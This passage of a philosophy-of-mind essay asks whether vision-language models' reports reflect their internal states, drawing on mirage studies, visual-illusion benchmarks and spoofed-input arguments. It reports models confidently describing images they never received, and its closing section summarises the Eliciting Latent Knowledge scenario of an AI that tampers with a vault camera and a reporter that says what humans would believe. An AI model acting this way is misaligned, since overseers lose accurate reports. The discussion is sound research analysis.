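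Even a perfect self-report would not settle the dispute about the repainted room, where red and blue things have changed places. Suppose that the model outputs "I notice a thought about red" whenever it is in a certain state, both before and after the move. The report depends on the state equally in both cases, whether the state now represents red or blue. A more reliable report also wouldn't determine whether a planted state refers to the original mug or its replacement.

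### Whether this is introspection

Zakharova argues that the lightweight definition doesn't describe introspection. One of her objections is that introspection takes time, so it needs a subject who persists throughout it. Birch describes a "persistent interlocutor illusion," in which a user seems to be talking to one lasting being, although each turn is a separate processing event that may happen in a different data center. The main link between turns is a written record of the conversation. Zakharova doesn't think such a record provides the psychological continuity of a person whose memories and beliefs carry over from one moment to the next.

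Comșa and Shanahan recognize part of this problem. One model could take over another's conversation and continue as if it had been there from the start, so they asked for the sentence and the judgment of its temperature within a single response. Zou and colleagues' experiment needs even less continuity, since they scored the first token of the answer. Zakharova allows that someone might accept a subject that exists only for a moment, so her argument doesn't depend entirely on persistence.

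Her next objection is that Gemini's temperature reports allow a kind of mistake that introspection seems to rule out. A person can be wrong about whether she is hungry or anxious, but when she feels hungry it makes no sense for her to wonder whether the hunger is someone else's. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Gemini's reports lack it because the model would judge its own sentence and another model's sentence the same way. As Zakharova puts it, the question "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?" makes sense.

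Concept injection partly avoids this objection, since another reader couldn't find evidence of the injection in any text. But a model's internal states can also represent the thoughts of a user or a character in a story. Lindsey leaves open how far models connect particular states with the assistant they are playing rather than with anyone else in the conversation. So a model might output "I notice a thought about a mug" in response to a state that represents what the user is thinking about.

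Finally, Zakharova objects that the lightweight definition describes mere self-monitoring. A smart heating system can measure the temperature in each room, adjust its radiators and send updates to the owner's phone. It monitors its own states and uses the information to control what it does, but nobody thinks it introspects. Defenders of the definition could reply that the system's states aren't mental. She answers that the mechanism might be exactly the same if they were mental, so the definition still wouldn't explain what makes some self-monitoring introspective.

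These objections seem strong if the question is whether a model knows its own mind, but using a report as evidence of an internal state requires much less. The owner of the heating system can learn her bedroom's temperature from her phone as long as the reading depends on the right thermometer. It doesn't matter whether the system has a self or could confuse its readings with a neighbor's. Similarly, "I notice a thought about a mug" can be evidence that a certain state is active in a network even if "I" refers to nobody.

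The lighter notion is enough only for the neutral version of the argument's first step. The original version is about what it is like to be in a state, and a heating system could report its temperature perfectly even if there were nothing it is like to be that system.

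## Whether reports follow the picture: tests with missing and altered images

Concept injection changes a model's internal state but not its input. Other experiments remove or alter the picture to test whether the model's answer changes with it. They test for something like the dependence on the scene that Lewis required for seeing. If a model outputs "I see a red mug" no matter which picture it receives, or when it receives none, the sentence is poor evidence of what its perceptual states refer to.

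### Questions about images that aren't there

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked leading models about images they had not supplied. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, handwriting and floor plans. A typical question is "What is the license plate number shown?" The researchers sent each question as text alone, with no hint that an image was missing. GPT-5 then checked the responses. A response counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

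The models included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described images that had not been provided more than 60 percent of the time. A University of Virginia lesson plan about the experiment lists rates of 90.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81 percent for GPT-5.1.

Some answers were specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas license plate and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. The models also contradicted one another. When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. When asked to identify an object in the sky, Gemini 3 Pro answered Mars, Claude Sonnet 4.5 the Moon and GPT-4.1 Saturn, and each described features that fit its answer.

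Asadi and colleagues use "mirage" for a model's description of an input it never received. They distinguish this from hallucination in the engineer's sense, where the model adds detail to a real input. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between hallucination and illusion.

The mirage rate depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90 and 100 percent. The consumer chat apps noticed missing images more often than the programming interfaces used in the main test, but adding the false statement "Number of attachments: 1" raised the apps' rates to a similar level. A model that accepts this statement may describe an image even if it could otherwise have detected that there wasn't one, so some mirages may come from going along with the user's assumption.

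Training also affects whether a model admits that an image is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed the images from a set of questions about charts and measured how often models answered deceptively. The rate was 87 percent for o3, an earlier model, and 9 percent for gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had rewarded for admitting that it couldn't complete a task when something such as an image was missing. The high rates that Asadi and colleagues found for GPT-5 models don't necessarily conflict with this, because the two studies asked different questions and counted responses differently. A model that has learned to admit that a chart is missing might still describe a missing photograph of a bird.

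### Right answers without the picture

A model can't accurately describe an image it wasn't given, but its short answer to a question about that image can still match the answer key. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six benchmarks, with and without the images. They defined a mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average.

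On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, GPT-5.1 answered 76.0 percent of questions correctly with images and 47.9 percent (829 of 1,730) without them. Its mirage score was 47.9/76.0, or about 63 percent. Part of this is luck, since random guessing among four options would be right 25 percent of the time and give a score of about 33 percent.

A mirage score of 70 percent also doesn't mean that a model ignores the picture 70 percent of the time. If a model correctly answers "yes" to a question about an X-ray, and would have given the same answer without the X-ray, it may still have used the X-ray when it had one.

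Asadi and colleagues found better evidence that the models use pictures when they removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 428 of the MMMU-Pro questions, and GPT-5.1 answered 67.1 percent of them correctly with the images, which is more than guessing can explain. On MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, 240 of 1,042 questions remained, and GPT-5.1 answered only 15.4 percent correctly, below the 20 percent expected from random guessing among five options. The procedure removes questions that are easy for any reason, so the remaining ones may be unusually hard. Still, GPT-5.1's good results on the full MicroVQA benchmark were weak evidence that it could interpret the images.

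The researchers also took a small language model that couldn't process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Its explanations resembled descriptions of X-rays and were sometimes indistinguishable from real ones. No state in this model had any connection to a particular patient's X-ray, so neither its accuracy nor its visual language could be evidence that it was referring to one.

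In another test, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they used. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without this instruction in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. They conclude that the model has at least two ways of operating. When it responds as if an image were present, it may draw on hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when it guesses openly.

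This explanation is plausible, but the test involved only one model, which was told both to guess and to give a reason for its answer. Either instruction could have affected accuracy. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the two ways of operating from the model's answers and didn't identify a mechanism inside it.

### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Write Q for the question, V for the image and A for the answer. The best possible model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model that uses them, and the difference is:

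I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H measures uncertainty, so the difference is how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the answer to "What color is the mug?" is "red" in 90 percent of the training examples and "blue" in the rest, and the image always settles it. Using the image then lowers the loss by about 0.47 bits. If the two colors were equally common, it would lower the loss by a full bit. The easier it is to predict answers from questions, the less training rewards a model for using the image.

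Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing images, so nothing in the training rewards a model for pointing out that an image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model instead answers as if it had been given whatever kind of image its training makes most likely. This would fit another result from Asadi and colleagues, who repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that were not provided. The model reported diseases more often than normal results, perhaps because people tend to publish medical images that show something noteworthy.

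In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported tests on ten open models. They showed each question with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. When the image was black or wrong, the models answered as if it supported the question in 45 to 88 percent of cases. The researchers then trained the models on similar examples in which the right response was to decline, and the range fell to between 3 and 18 percent. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the averages over four training runs were:

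| Image shown | Mirages before training | Mirages after training |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, but of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |

The training also made the model decline to answer more of the questions that came with the correct image, about 15 percent, up from about 3 percent. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the same model only on questions with correct images, its mirage rate on black and wrong images rose from 45 to 96 percent. Training a model to answer questions about pictures can therefore make its answers depend less on whether it has the right picture.

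In the same model family, the original rate fell from 45 percent at 7 billion parameters to 28 percent at 72 billion. All these rates are probably somewhat too high, because human raters agreed with only about 60 percent of the automatic judge's decisions that a response was a mirage.

The model may have used the picture in some of the remaining errors. If a hospital attaches another patient's chest X-ray to a question, the model may respond to that X-ray perfectly well but have no way to detect that it is the wrong one. The user's phrase "this X-ray" then refers to one image while the model's state depends on another, and the model's answer may not reveal the difference. People found these cases hard too, and two human raters disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases.

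### Matching answers from different internal states

If a model gives the same answer with and without a picture, its internal activity might show whether the picture made a difference. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, published a study in June that looked for such signs in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. They ran each question with its picture and again without it, and classified the answer that the model gave with the picture:

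- **Mirage-like:** the model gave the same answer, in similar words, without the picture.
- **Not mirage-like:** without the picture, the model expressed uncertainty or pointed out that it needed one.

They set aside ambiguous cases, such as those in which the model confidently gave different answers with and without the picture.

The two groups of questions might have differed in topic or style, which alone would have made them easy to tell apart. So Ben-Levi and colleagues had another model rephrase each question four times without changing its meaning. Sometimes the rephrasing moved the answer from one group to the other. They paired such answers to get examples with the same picture and almost the same question.

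They then trained linear probes on the activations recorded while the picture was present. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to decide which group an answer belongs to. On radiology questions, probes of the main activations in each layer were right 75 percent of the time for Ovis and 72 percent for Qwen, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the answers was right 62 percent of the time for Ovis and 59 percent for Qwen. The activations therefore seem to contain information that the words don't, though the probes' advantage was much smaller on some other benchmarks.

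Another type of probe used the difference between a model's activations with and without the picture, and was right 96 to 97 percent of the time on the radiology questions. But Ben-Levi and colleagues had grouped the answers by what the model output without the picture, so information from that run may have made the task much easier.

They propose that mirages arise in two ways. A model may answer from the text alone, using patterns in how people write questions and answers (textual biases). Or it may construct false visual content, an internal state like the one a real picture would cause, and answer from that (spurious images).

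Their evidence comes mainly from differences between benchmarks. They used GPT-5-mini to judge whether a person would need the picture to answer each question that had received a mirage-like answer. By its judgment, 98 percent of the radiology questions required the picture, compared with about half of those in MedXpertQA, another medical benchmark. The wording of the radiology questions also lowered Ovis's average confidence in the correct answer, while the wording in the other benchmarks raised it. A model that can't get the answer from the words may have to construct something like a picture.

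Other results fit the two-route account less well. Probes trained on one kind of question at a time did not do better, as they should have if each kind mostly led to one kind of mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues also found no detectable signal in the vision encoder or in the part that connects it to the language model, so any false visual content would have to be in the language model's layers. They call the account a hypothesis based on correlations, and say that testing it would require changing the activations to see how the answers change.

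These results are another counterexample to the claim that matching reports come from matching internal states, even if the two-route account is wrong. A model can give nearly the same answer with or without a picture, but only the run with the picture contains visual tokens, so the internal states behind the two answers differ.

If the account is right, it also affects what the states are about. A model with an unplugged camera might output "I see a red mug." If a spurious image caused that output, the image could misrepresent the scene, as a planted state could. But if a textual bias caused it, there may be no perceptual state for the sentence to report.

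### Illusions that aren't illusions

Removing an image shows whether a model needs it to answer, but not which features of the image affect the answer. Researchers have used visual illusions to study the effects of those features. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles are the same size, but the one surrounded by small circles looks bigger than the one surrounded by large circles. If a model reports that the first one looks bigger, the surrounding circles may have affected the model somewhat as they affect people, or the model may have recognized a famous figure and repeated what people say about it.

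In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tried to separate these possibilities by changing ten well-known figures so that they no longer fooled anyone. He called the results illusion-illusions. In one, the two circles really were different sizes. In another, an ordinary duck replaced the drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit. He also made simpler control images to check that the models could answer the basic questions.

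Ullman tested eight models in December 2024. The three leading ones, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, usually recognized the real illusions or gave the answer people would give, but they also treated most of the illusion-illusions as illusions. When he added "In the following visual illusion" to the questions, they did so for all or nearly all of the illusion-illusions. They also described some of the control images as illusions, although he hadn't designed those to resemble one.

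Ullman concluded that the models had probably matched each image to similar ones in their training data, and that their answers to the real illusions didn't show humanlike perception. The experiment was small and the models are now old. He declined to discuss whether the models had any subjective sense of how the images looked, and noted that some people would object to using the word "illusion" for a system that only outputs text.

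### Changing the right answer

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 27 illusions and 15 models in a test called VI-Probe. The original images were classic illusions, such as the Ebbinghaus figure with two equal circles. To make the altered images, the researchers changed a relevant property, such as the ratio of the circles' sizes, by varying amounts, so that the correct answer changed from "same" to "different." They also made a control for each image by removing the pattern that causes the illusion, which in the Ebbinghaus figure is the surrounding circles.

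They asked two opposite questions about each image, such as whether the circles were the same size and whether they were different sizes. A model got credit only if it answered both correctly. Random answers would therefore earn credit about 25 percent of the time. These are the results for two of the models:

| Model and images | Original | Altered | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
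| GPT-5, illusions | 91.72% | 4.45% | 87.27 |
| GPT-5, controls | 96.55% | 52.24% | 44.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, illusions | 67.93% | 27.55% | 40.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, controls | 88.97% | 49.17% | 39.80 |

GPT-5 averaged 48 percent over the two kinds of illusion image, but its accuracy differed greatly between them. On the altered illusions it scored far below chance, so it wasn't guessing at random. It mostly kept giving the answer that is correct for the famous version of the figure.

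The control images show that the illusion pattern caused only part of the drop. GPT-5 also failed on almost half of the altered controls, which contained no famous figure to recognize, so some of the differences were probably hard for it to detect. Sun and colleagues estimate how much the pattern matters by dividing the drop on illusions by the drop on controls. The ratio is 87.27/44.31, or about 1.97, for GPT-5 and about 1.01 for Claude Opus 4.1, whose accuracy dropped about as much without the illusion pattern as with it.

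Sun and colleagues infer from such results that models fail for different reasons. They think GPT-5's memory of the famous figures overrides what is in the picture, while in Claude Opus 4.1 memory and visual information compete. The Qwen models' accuracy dropped more on the controls than on the illusions, which they take as a sign of limited vision. These explanations rely largely on patterns of accuracy, which more than one mechanism could produce.

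Sun and colleagues told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the objects carefully. On illusions of size, this instruction raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered images by 64 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on the originals by 84 points. They conclude that the instruction switched the model from memory to visual analysis. But this result is especially hard to interpret, because accuracy would also have risen on the altered images and fallen on the originals if the instruction had just made GPT-5 answer "different" more often.

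### Eight ways to ask about a line

In Sun and colleagues' test, the correct answer depended on how things really were. A study from November compared such questions with questions about how things look. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) drew 300 new images based on 25 illusions, so no model could have been trained on those exact images.

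One of the illusions was the Müller-Lyer figure, which has two equal lines with short fins at their ends. A line looks longer if its fins open outward than if they fold back over it like arrowheads. Watanabe drew three versions of every illusion:

- **Normal:** the fins make, say, the top line look longer.
- **Reversed:** the fins are the other way around, so the bottom line looks longer.
- **Control:** the lines have no fins.

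Each version came in four drawings with different colors, sizes and layouts. Watanabe then used eight types of question, which for two equal lines went roughly as follows:

1. State falsely that the bottom line is slightly longer, and ask which line looks longer even so.
2. Ask which line looks longer.
3. Warn the model not to be fooled by appearances, and ask again.
4. Ask which line is actually longer.
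5. State that the figure is an illusion, and ask which line looks longer.
6. State what kind of illusion it is, and ask the same question.
7. Name the illusion, and ask the same question.
8. State that the lines are the same length, and ask which looks longer even so.

The false statement in the first question always favored the line that the illusion makes look shorter. The models could answer "top," "bottom" or "same."

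In October 2026, Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without thinking, a setting that lets a model reason before it answers. Each type of question had three wordings, and each model received every combination of image and wording 16 times in each setting. This produced 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers per model in each setting, or 460,800 in total.

### Measuring the direction of an answer

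A model might answer "top" because the fins affected it or because it tends to choose "top." Watanabe's direction measure, D, separates these explanations. It leaves out "same" answers and gives the share of the remaining answers that name the side favored by the illusion:

D = n(illusion side) / [n(illusion side) + n(other side)]

Suppose two models each say which of two lines looks longer, 100 times on normal images, where it should be the top line, and 100 times on reversed images, where it should be the bottom line.

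| | Normal images | Reversed images | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that prefers "top" | 80 top, 20 bottom | 80 top, 20 bottom | (80 + 20)/200 = 0.50 |
| Model that follows the fins | 90 top, 10 bottom | 20 top, 80 bottom | (90 + 80)/200 = 0.85 |

Reversing the fins shows that only one model's answers depend on them, although both models seem susceptible to the illusion on the normal images alone. D leaves out "same" answers, so it can be high even for a model that rarely names a side. Watanabe therefore also reports how often each model gave the illusion answer overall.

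Twelve of the illusions used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a figure contains a triangle, and had no sides to compare. For these, Watanabe subtracted the rate of illusion answers on the control images from the rate on the normal and reversed images. If a model answers yes for 95 percent of the illusion images and 94 percent of the controls, the effect of the illusion pattern is only 0.01.

### What is longer and what looks longer

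The type of question made a large difference. The last column gives the average D for the 13 illusions with two sides.

| Model | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers about looks, after hearing the truth | D after hearing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, no thinking | 13% | 71% | 0.55 |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking | 3% | 81% | 0.77 |
| Sonnet 5.5, no thinking | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 |
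| Sonnet 5.5, thinking | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 |

The models gave almost no illusion answers when asked about the physical fact, but they gave them again when asked about appearance, even when told the name of the illusion or the correct answer. Only the warning not to be fooled reduced illusion answers about appearance, perhaps because the models sometimes took it as a request for the physical fact.

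Haiku's results with thinking turned off show why D is necessary. It gave the illusion answer 71 percent of the time after being told the truth, but its D was close to 0.5, so its choice of side hardly depended on the illusion pattern. The phrase "even so" may have led it to name a side.

For Sonnet with thinking, D averaged 0.85 (95 percent confidence interval 0.74 to 0.96) but varied widely between illusions. It was 1.00 for the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus illusions, but 0.50 for the Jastrow illusion, in which one of two identical curved shapes looks larger. By Watanabe's statistical standard, the illusion pattern affected Sonnet's answers for 16 of the 25 figures.

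The questions with a false statement provide further evidence that Sonnet's answers depended on the pictures. On control images, when Sonnet named a side, it usually named the one described as longer in the statement. On illusion images, it usually named the opposite side, which the illusion made look longer. Haiku without thinking tended to contradict the false statement even on control images, so its answers on illusion images can't provide the same evidence.

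It is less clear why the models did so well on questions about the physical fact. They might have compared the lines accurately, or recognized the illusion and given the well-known answer that the lines are equal. Watanabe also tested them on control images that had a real difference of 10 percent but no illusion pattern, and in three of the four settings the answers were right at least 99 percent of the time. Success on controls doesn't rule out that the models recognized the illusions, since GPT-5 did much better on Sun and colleagues' altered controls than on their altered illusions. A stronger test would put real differences into the illusion images as well.

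### The same answer without the illusion pattern

For five figures, models gave the illusion answer even when the control image lacked the pattern that causes the illusion. In the Kanizsa triangle, three notched discs make people see the outline of a triangle that isn't there. Watanabe turned the notches outward, which removes the effect, but the models still reported a triangle in 90 to 100 percent of answers. They also called a set of circles a spiral, as people do with the Fraser illusion, and reported motion or shimmering in controls for the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern, at rates of 94 to 100 percent. In an earlier check, summaries of the models' thinking included the illusion's name and typical answer before the models responded.

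The fifth figure was the rotating snakes, a still image in which rings of colored shapes seem to turn. Sonnet and Haiku both usually reported rotation in the control image, which people don't see as moving. But the models differed when they had to name the direction in the real illusion. With thinking, Sonnet almost always named the direction that the pattern of light and dark predicts, with a D of 0.99 for the neutral question. Haiku tended to name the same direction whether the pattern was normal or reversed.

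So Sonnet's report of rotation in the snakes figure may have depended on recognizing the figure, while the direction it named depended on details of the picture. The report "It looks red to me" may also depend on both recognition and the details of the picture.

### Learned descriptions of appearance

Watanabe lists several limits. No human participants viewed the images, so some of the drawings may affect people less than the classic figures do, or differently. Both models came from Anthropic and could give only one-word answers. Repeating a question 16 times doesn't show how other versions of a model would respond. The phrase "even so" may also have biased the models toward naming a side, although D and the control images partly correct for this.

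The most important limit concerns the difference between asking what is true of a figure and asking how it looks. The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who have measured them. Psychologists call this cognitive impenetrability, which means that what people know doesn't change how things look to them. The models' answers followed a similar pattern, but Watanabe thinks the models may equally have learned how people describe these figures, and that the data fit both explanations.

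Reversing the fins doesn't rule out learned descriptions. Suppose a model has learned in training that people say a line with outward fins "looks longer." The model could detect which line has outward fins, name that line when the question is about looks, and answer "same" when the question is about the fact. It would name the other line when the fins were reversed, so its D could be 1.00. It would also give the same answers after being told that the lines are equal, because people describe the figure that way even when they know this.

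In this model, the report "The top line looks longer" would depend on the picture, but no internal state would have to represent the top line as longer. The state behind the report might represent only the direction of the fins, and represent it accurately. In another model, the fins might distort a state that represents length, so the report would come from a state that misrepresents the line's length. The two models would give the same reports on every image in Watanabe's test.

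## What a spoofed input can show about reference

A spoofed input is sensory data made to look as if it came from a scene that isn't there, such as the recording of the mug. Two models that give the same reports about every illusion may still differ internally, and an experimenter could look for that difference, but spoofed inputs can leave no internal difference to find. A test could decide between the positions on reference only if they predicted different observations, and a good enough recording shows that reports can't be those observations.

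### Identical inputs

Let x be the array of pixel values that reaches the model, c the text of the conversation, W the weights and s the random seed, a number that settles every random choice the software makes. The network computes its internal states h and its output y from these alone:

h = F(W, c, s, x)

y = G(W, c, s, x)

The argument then goes as follows:

1. In one run, the camera sends an array while the original mug is on the desk. In another run, the desk is empty and someone sends a stored copy of the same array.
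2. The weights, conversation and seed are the same in both runs.
3. A function always gives the same result for the same arguments, so h and y are the same in both runs.
4. If the model's state refers to the mug in one run and to nothing in the other, the difference has to come from what caused the array or from the history of the system, and y can't reveal it.

If the seed varied, the two runs might produce different words, but only by chance, because the probabilities would still match.

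Asking the model whether the picture is live doesn't help, since the question is part of the conversation in both runs. Suppose one picture in 100 is a perfect copy. A model that always answers "live" is right 99 percent of the time but catches no copies. A model that answers "copy" for a random tenth of the pictures catches a tenth of the copies but also rejects a tenth of the live pictures. Training can't improve on this, because nothing in the array distinguishes a copy from a live picture.

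Most fakes are imperfect, so a model might detect one from small differences in the pixels, though this can be hard even when the differences are visible. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) reports that models such as CLIP often struggle to tell real objects from look-alikes. A model's reports can also fail to distinguish situations in which its inputs or activations clearly differ. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between models' descriptions of real images and of missing ones, and *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) notes that a model may describe an injected concept as an object in the picture.

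The argument doesn't show that externalism is true. An externalist can say that the two states refer to different things, while Farkas can say that they have the same content and that no further kind of content is needed. A naive realist can add that the experiences differ in character, but the report doesn't reveal that difference either.

### Which link in the chain

Even when the original mug is on the desk, it is only one of several causes of the report. Light from the mug reaches the sensor, the sensor produces pixel values, the network encodes them, and the resulting state leads to the report. If someone paints the mug blue, every later step changes. The state therefore depends on the light and the pixels as well as on the mug, and dependence alone doesn't show which of them it represents.

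Philosophers call this the distality problem because the mug is at the distal (far) end of the chain. The disjunction problem concerns cases that seem to be mistakes, but the distality problem arises even when everything works normally. Whether the recording causes an error depends on what the state represents. If it represents a pattern of pixels, it is accurate in both runs, but if it represents a mug on the desk, it is wrong when the desk is empty.

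Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, takes it as a basic fact that perception represents external objects, not light waves or images on the retina. The difficulty is explaining why. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, uses the example of cells in a toad's midbrain that become active when a worm goes by. A mechanism in the toad has the function of activating these cells in response to worms, but also in response to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, since that is how it detects worms. Appealing to function therefore doesn't settle whether the cells represent worms or retinal patterns.

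Karen Neander proposed choosing between the worm and the pattern on the retina by looking at which carries information about the other. The pattern carries information about the worm but not vice versa, so the animal's state represents the worm. By the same rule, the model's state represents the mug and not the pixels.

Schulte objects with an imagined case in which insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads hunt the red ones because they need potassium. The color carries information about the potassium, so Neander's rule seems to imply that the toads see potassium, whereas she wanted perception to represent surface features. The mug example raises a similar problem. If developers trained a robot to fetch decaf in an office where only the red mugs contain it, the rule might imply that the robot's visual state represents decaf.

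Fodor's own theory of content doesn't clearly help either. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, he held that a concept represents an object if the two have a lawful causal connection and the concept's connections with other things depend on that one, but it doesn't depend on them. If an engineer retrains the network so that mug-like pixels no longer trigger the state, mugs will stop triggering it too. If she covers the lens instead, mugs will stop triggering it, but mug-like pixels still would. The connection with mugs therefore seems to depend on the connection with pixels, whereas Fodor's theory requires the reverse for the state to represent mugs.

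### Constancy

Schulte's own solution relies on constancy mechanisms, which produce the same response to an object while the signals from it vary. A mug that is 96 pixels wide in a picture taken from one meter away will be about 48 pixels wide from two meters. If the network enters the same mug-related state both times, the mug, rather than any single pattern of pixels, explains what the two cases have in common.

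An opponent could say that the state represents a long list of pixel patterns joined by "or." Schulte rules this out by requiring a state's content to be its least disjunctive normal cause. If two causes are equally simple, he chooses the more immediate one, so the toads in his story see a red speck rather than potassium.

Garson considers the rule against disjunctions ad hoc and prefers a solution from Dretske. Suppose a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either triggers the same state. The state isn't about the sight or the sound in particular, since each is only one way of detecting the snake. If the rat can also learn to recognize the snake by smell, the list of possible signs has no fixed end, so no list of signs can give the state's content.

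A model with fixed weights fits this solution less well, because training no longer adds signs that trigger its states. A user could still add one, for example by telling the model that a beep means the mug is on its coaster. Schulte's *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022) defends his account against Garson and argues that the Dretskean alternative has its own problems, including one about response functions that change.

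Tyler Burge gives constancy an even larger role, holding that a sensory state represents something if and only if it comes from a constancy mechanism. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, explain that a single image of a table could have come from tables of many different shapes, and that the visual system favors causes that are likely in its normal environment and disregards the rest. This suggests that the network responds to the recorded array as if it came from a mug, because a mug is a likely cause and a replayed picture is an unlikely one. On this account, the network's state misrepresents the desk.

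Adams and Maher deny that constancy is enough for representation, because they think a constancy mechanism doesn't differ from a mere sensory response in the right way. A camera's automatic white balance supports their view. It keeps a mug's recorded color fairly steady as the lighting changes, but few people would conclude that the white balance represents the mug.

In *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether models' answers follow objects or their appearances. They collected 546 photographs containing mirrors or glass. In one, five cats are visible, but there are only four, because one also appears in a mirror. They asked 40 models groups of questions about the scenes, such as how many cats are visible and how many there really are. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question correctly in 13.36 percent of the groups, while five people averaged about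 96 percent.

That standard is strict. With seven independent questions in a group, a model that got each one right 75 percent of the time would get all seven right in only about 13 percent of groups (0.75⁷). But the models were also better at counting appearances than at working out which appearances belonged to the same object, so their answers often followed appearances when the question was about objects. This doesn't show that their states represent appearances, since a person who mistakes a cat's reflection for a second cat is still thinking about cats.

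### Use and training

Another proposal is that a state represents whatever must be present for the processes that use it to succeed. Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), contrasts information-based theories, which focus on a state's causes, with use-based theories, which focus on its effects. If a state guides a robot arm to a mug's handle, the arm will succeed only if a mug is there, even if the input has the right pixels.

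It is less clear what the later processes need in a model that only answers in words, because "a red mug on a desk" is a good caption for the recording too. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes cases in which a state's causal role captures its content, but the account assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content. The state's role might be to detect a mug-like pattern if an engineer describes the inputs as pixel values, or to detect a mug if she describes them as views of objects.

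*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that it matters which system uses a state. The researchers moved activation states from one language model to another. The transferred states had detectable effects, but the receiving model's text diverged in content from the source. This fits a theory based on use, though the researchers draw no conclusion about what the states refer to.

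Theories based on training history also give different answers for different systems. A typical vision-language model learns from stored photographs, so its mug state may have acquired the function of tracking what a picture shows. Then the recording is a normal input and the state may be accurate, even though the sentence "There is a mug on the desk" is false. If a robot's failed attempts to grasp things have changed its weights, we have better reason to think its state has the function of tracking mugs within reach, which would make the state inaccurate when the input is the recording.

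Burge objects to basing accuracy on function at all, because a sense can do its job without being accurate. An animal may survive better with fast, inaccurate senses than with slow, accurate ones.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a practical version of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action and chooses the action whose predicted video people would like best. Some actions protect the diamond. Others let a thief take it but leave a fake in its place or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video looks just as good.

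If the network predicts the video correctly by working out the effects of tampering, it must contain information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues ask how developers could train it to report that information. They consider training an extra part of the network, the reporter, on questions that people can answer with confidence. It could learn to do either of two things:

- **Direct translator:** it converts the network's information about the vault into an answer.
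- **Human simulator:** it works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer.

For the question "Is there a mug on the desk?", they would answer as follows:

| Situation | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live picture of the mug | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Live picture of an empty desk | No | No | No |
| Recording of the mug, with information about the replay inside the network | None | No | Yes |

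Both reporters match all the labels, so the training data don't favor either one. If people sometimes label a scene wrongly, the data favor the human simulator, which copies their mistakes. More cameras may help, but a sophisticated plan might fool those too. Christiano and colleagues also consider having a person tamper with the vault and then label what really happened. A reporter could match these labels by simulating a person who is better at spotting tricks, and still fail when the AI uses a trick that no person would understand.

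In the vault example, the network receives the planned actions as well as earlier video, so two plans that lead to the same final video are different inputs. The example therefore isn't a counterexample to the argument from identical inputs. If a perfect recording were the network's only source of information, the direct translator would also output "yes."

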